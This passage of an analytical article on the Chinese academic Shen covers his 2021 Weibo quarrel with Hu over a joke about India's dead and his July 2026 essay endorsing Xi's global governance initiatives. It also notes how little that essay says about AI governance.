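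Shen's defence is also hard to reconcile with his 2009 argument about national images and misjudgment. By that reasoning, an official joke about India's dead would make Indians see later Chinese actions as more hostile, whatever Beijing intended. The gorilla joke implies that a strong country need not care how others see it, which is roughly the attitude he had criticised in American cyber policy.

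Weibo users split into a "support Shen faction" and a "support Hu faction". Many of Shen's supporters called Hu two-faced or a "foreign lap dog", and some users thought China had long been too kind to a country that did not appreciate it. Hu's supporters called him a true patriot and said the other side was China's shame. They quoted the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, against singing in the lanes during a village funeral. One user found Shen's position puzzling because Hu's was closer to the official media line of humanitarianism and a "community with a shared future for mankind".

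The balance of opinion is hard to judge. The original post had at least 73,000 likes before its removal, according to China Digital Times' *CDT Weekly, May 1-7*, but those likes were for the commission's pictures and are weak evidence of what people thought of Shen. Censors did not clearly take his side. They deleted an early essay criticising the post but later left similar ones online.

In the quarrel, Shen took a harder line than Hu and spoke for nationalists who now found Hu too moderate. The New York Times counted both men among China's "most voluble nationalist media pundits", and Hu was the better-known provocateur abroad. Another Weibo user remarked that people had treated Hu as the face of radical nationalism ten years earlier but now saw him as evasive or even as a traitor, and wondered whether Hu or the times had changed.

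Mareike Ohlberg, who studies Chinese propaganda at the German Marshall Fund, attributed such episodes in general to party media outlets' competition for attention, which rewards provocative messages over conciliatory ones. She was describing the outlets, not Shen, but an academic who posts on the same platform faces some of the same incentives.

### The July 2026 essay

Shen kept his directorship after the dispute. On 28 July 2026 he published an essay in 人民政协报, the newspaper of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body, and signed it as director of the research base. Fudan's news site reposted the essay a month later.

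Shen's *以共商共建共享作答时代之问* (2026) is almost the opposite in tone of the 2021 posts. It takes its theme from Xi's speech on the Communist Party's 105th anniversary, in which Xi called for continued work on a community with a shared future for mankind, his name for the international order he wants. Shen also endorses a recent government white paper on global governance and its five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, putting people first and practical action. He writes that countries of every size should have an equal part in decisions and an equal share of the benefits, and that large countries should lead by example in equality, good faith and cooperation.

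He presents four of Xi's initiatives as one system. The Global Development Initiative deals with gaps in development, the Global Security Initiative with security dilemmas, the Global Civilization Initiative with exchange between cultures, and the Global Governance Initiative with reform of the international system. He cites the Belt and Road infrastructure programme, peacekeeping, climate policy, poverty reduction and public health as proof that China acts on these ideas. He condemns hegemony, double standards and governments that place their own rules above international law, without naming any country.

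Shen wants equal participation in decisions, and he also wants to uphold the authority of the United Nations and the principles of its Charter. These aims are in tension because the Charter gives China and four other states a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council. Shen does not discuss whether sovereign equality would require China to give up that privilege. The 2016 report set out what Washington accepted and rejected, but this essay presents only the Chinese position. It is therefore better evidence of what the government wanted said than of what Shen himself would argue.

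AI governance appears in a single clause, beside climate change and public health, as one of the global problems that no country can escape alone. The brevity is noticeable because eleven days earlier Xi had opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with four proposals on AI, which called for openness, awareness of risk, inclusiveness and solidarity. Jiang (2026), a Fudan colleague, responded directly to the proposals in *WAICO落地后，推动全球南方人工智能合作还需打通三个堵点*. Jiang wrote that a few countries hold most of the advanced computing power and models, that this leaves developing countries facing a serious gap, and that global rules risk splitting into rival camps.

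Shen raised similar concerns about the internet's root zone in 2016, but he has not applied that argument to AI in any known text. His only developed account of AI is the 2020 essay, which covers contact tracing and data analysis and was written before chatbots and AI agents became widespread.
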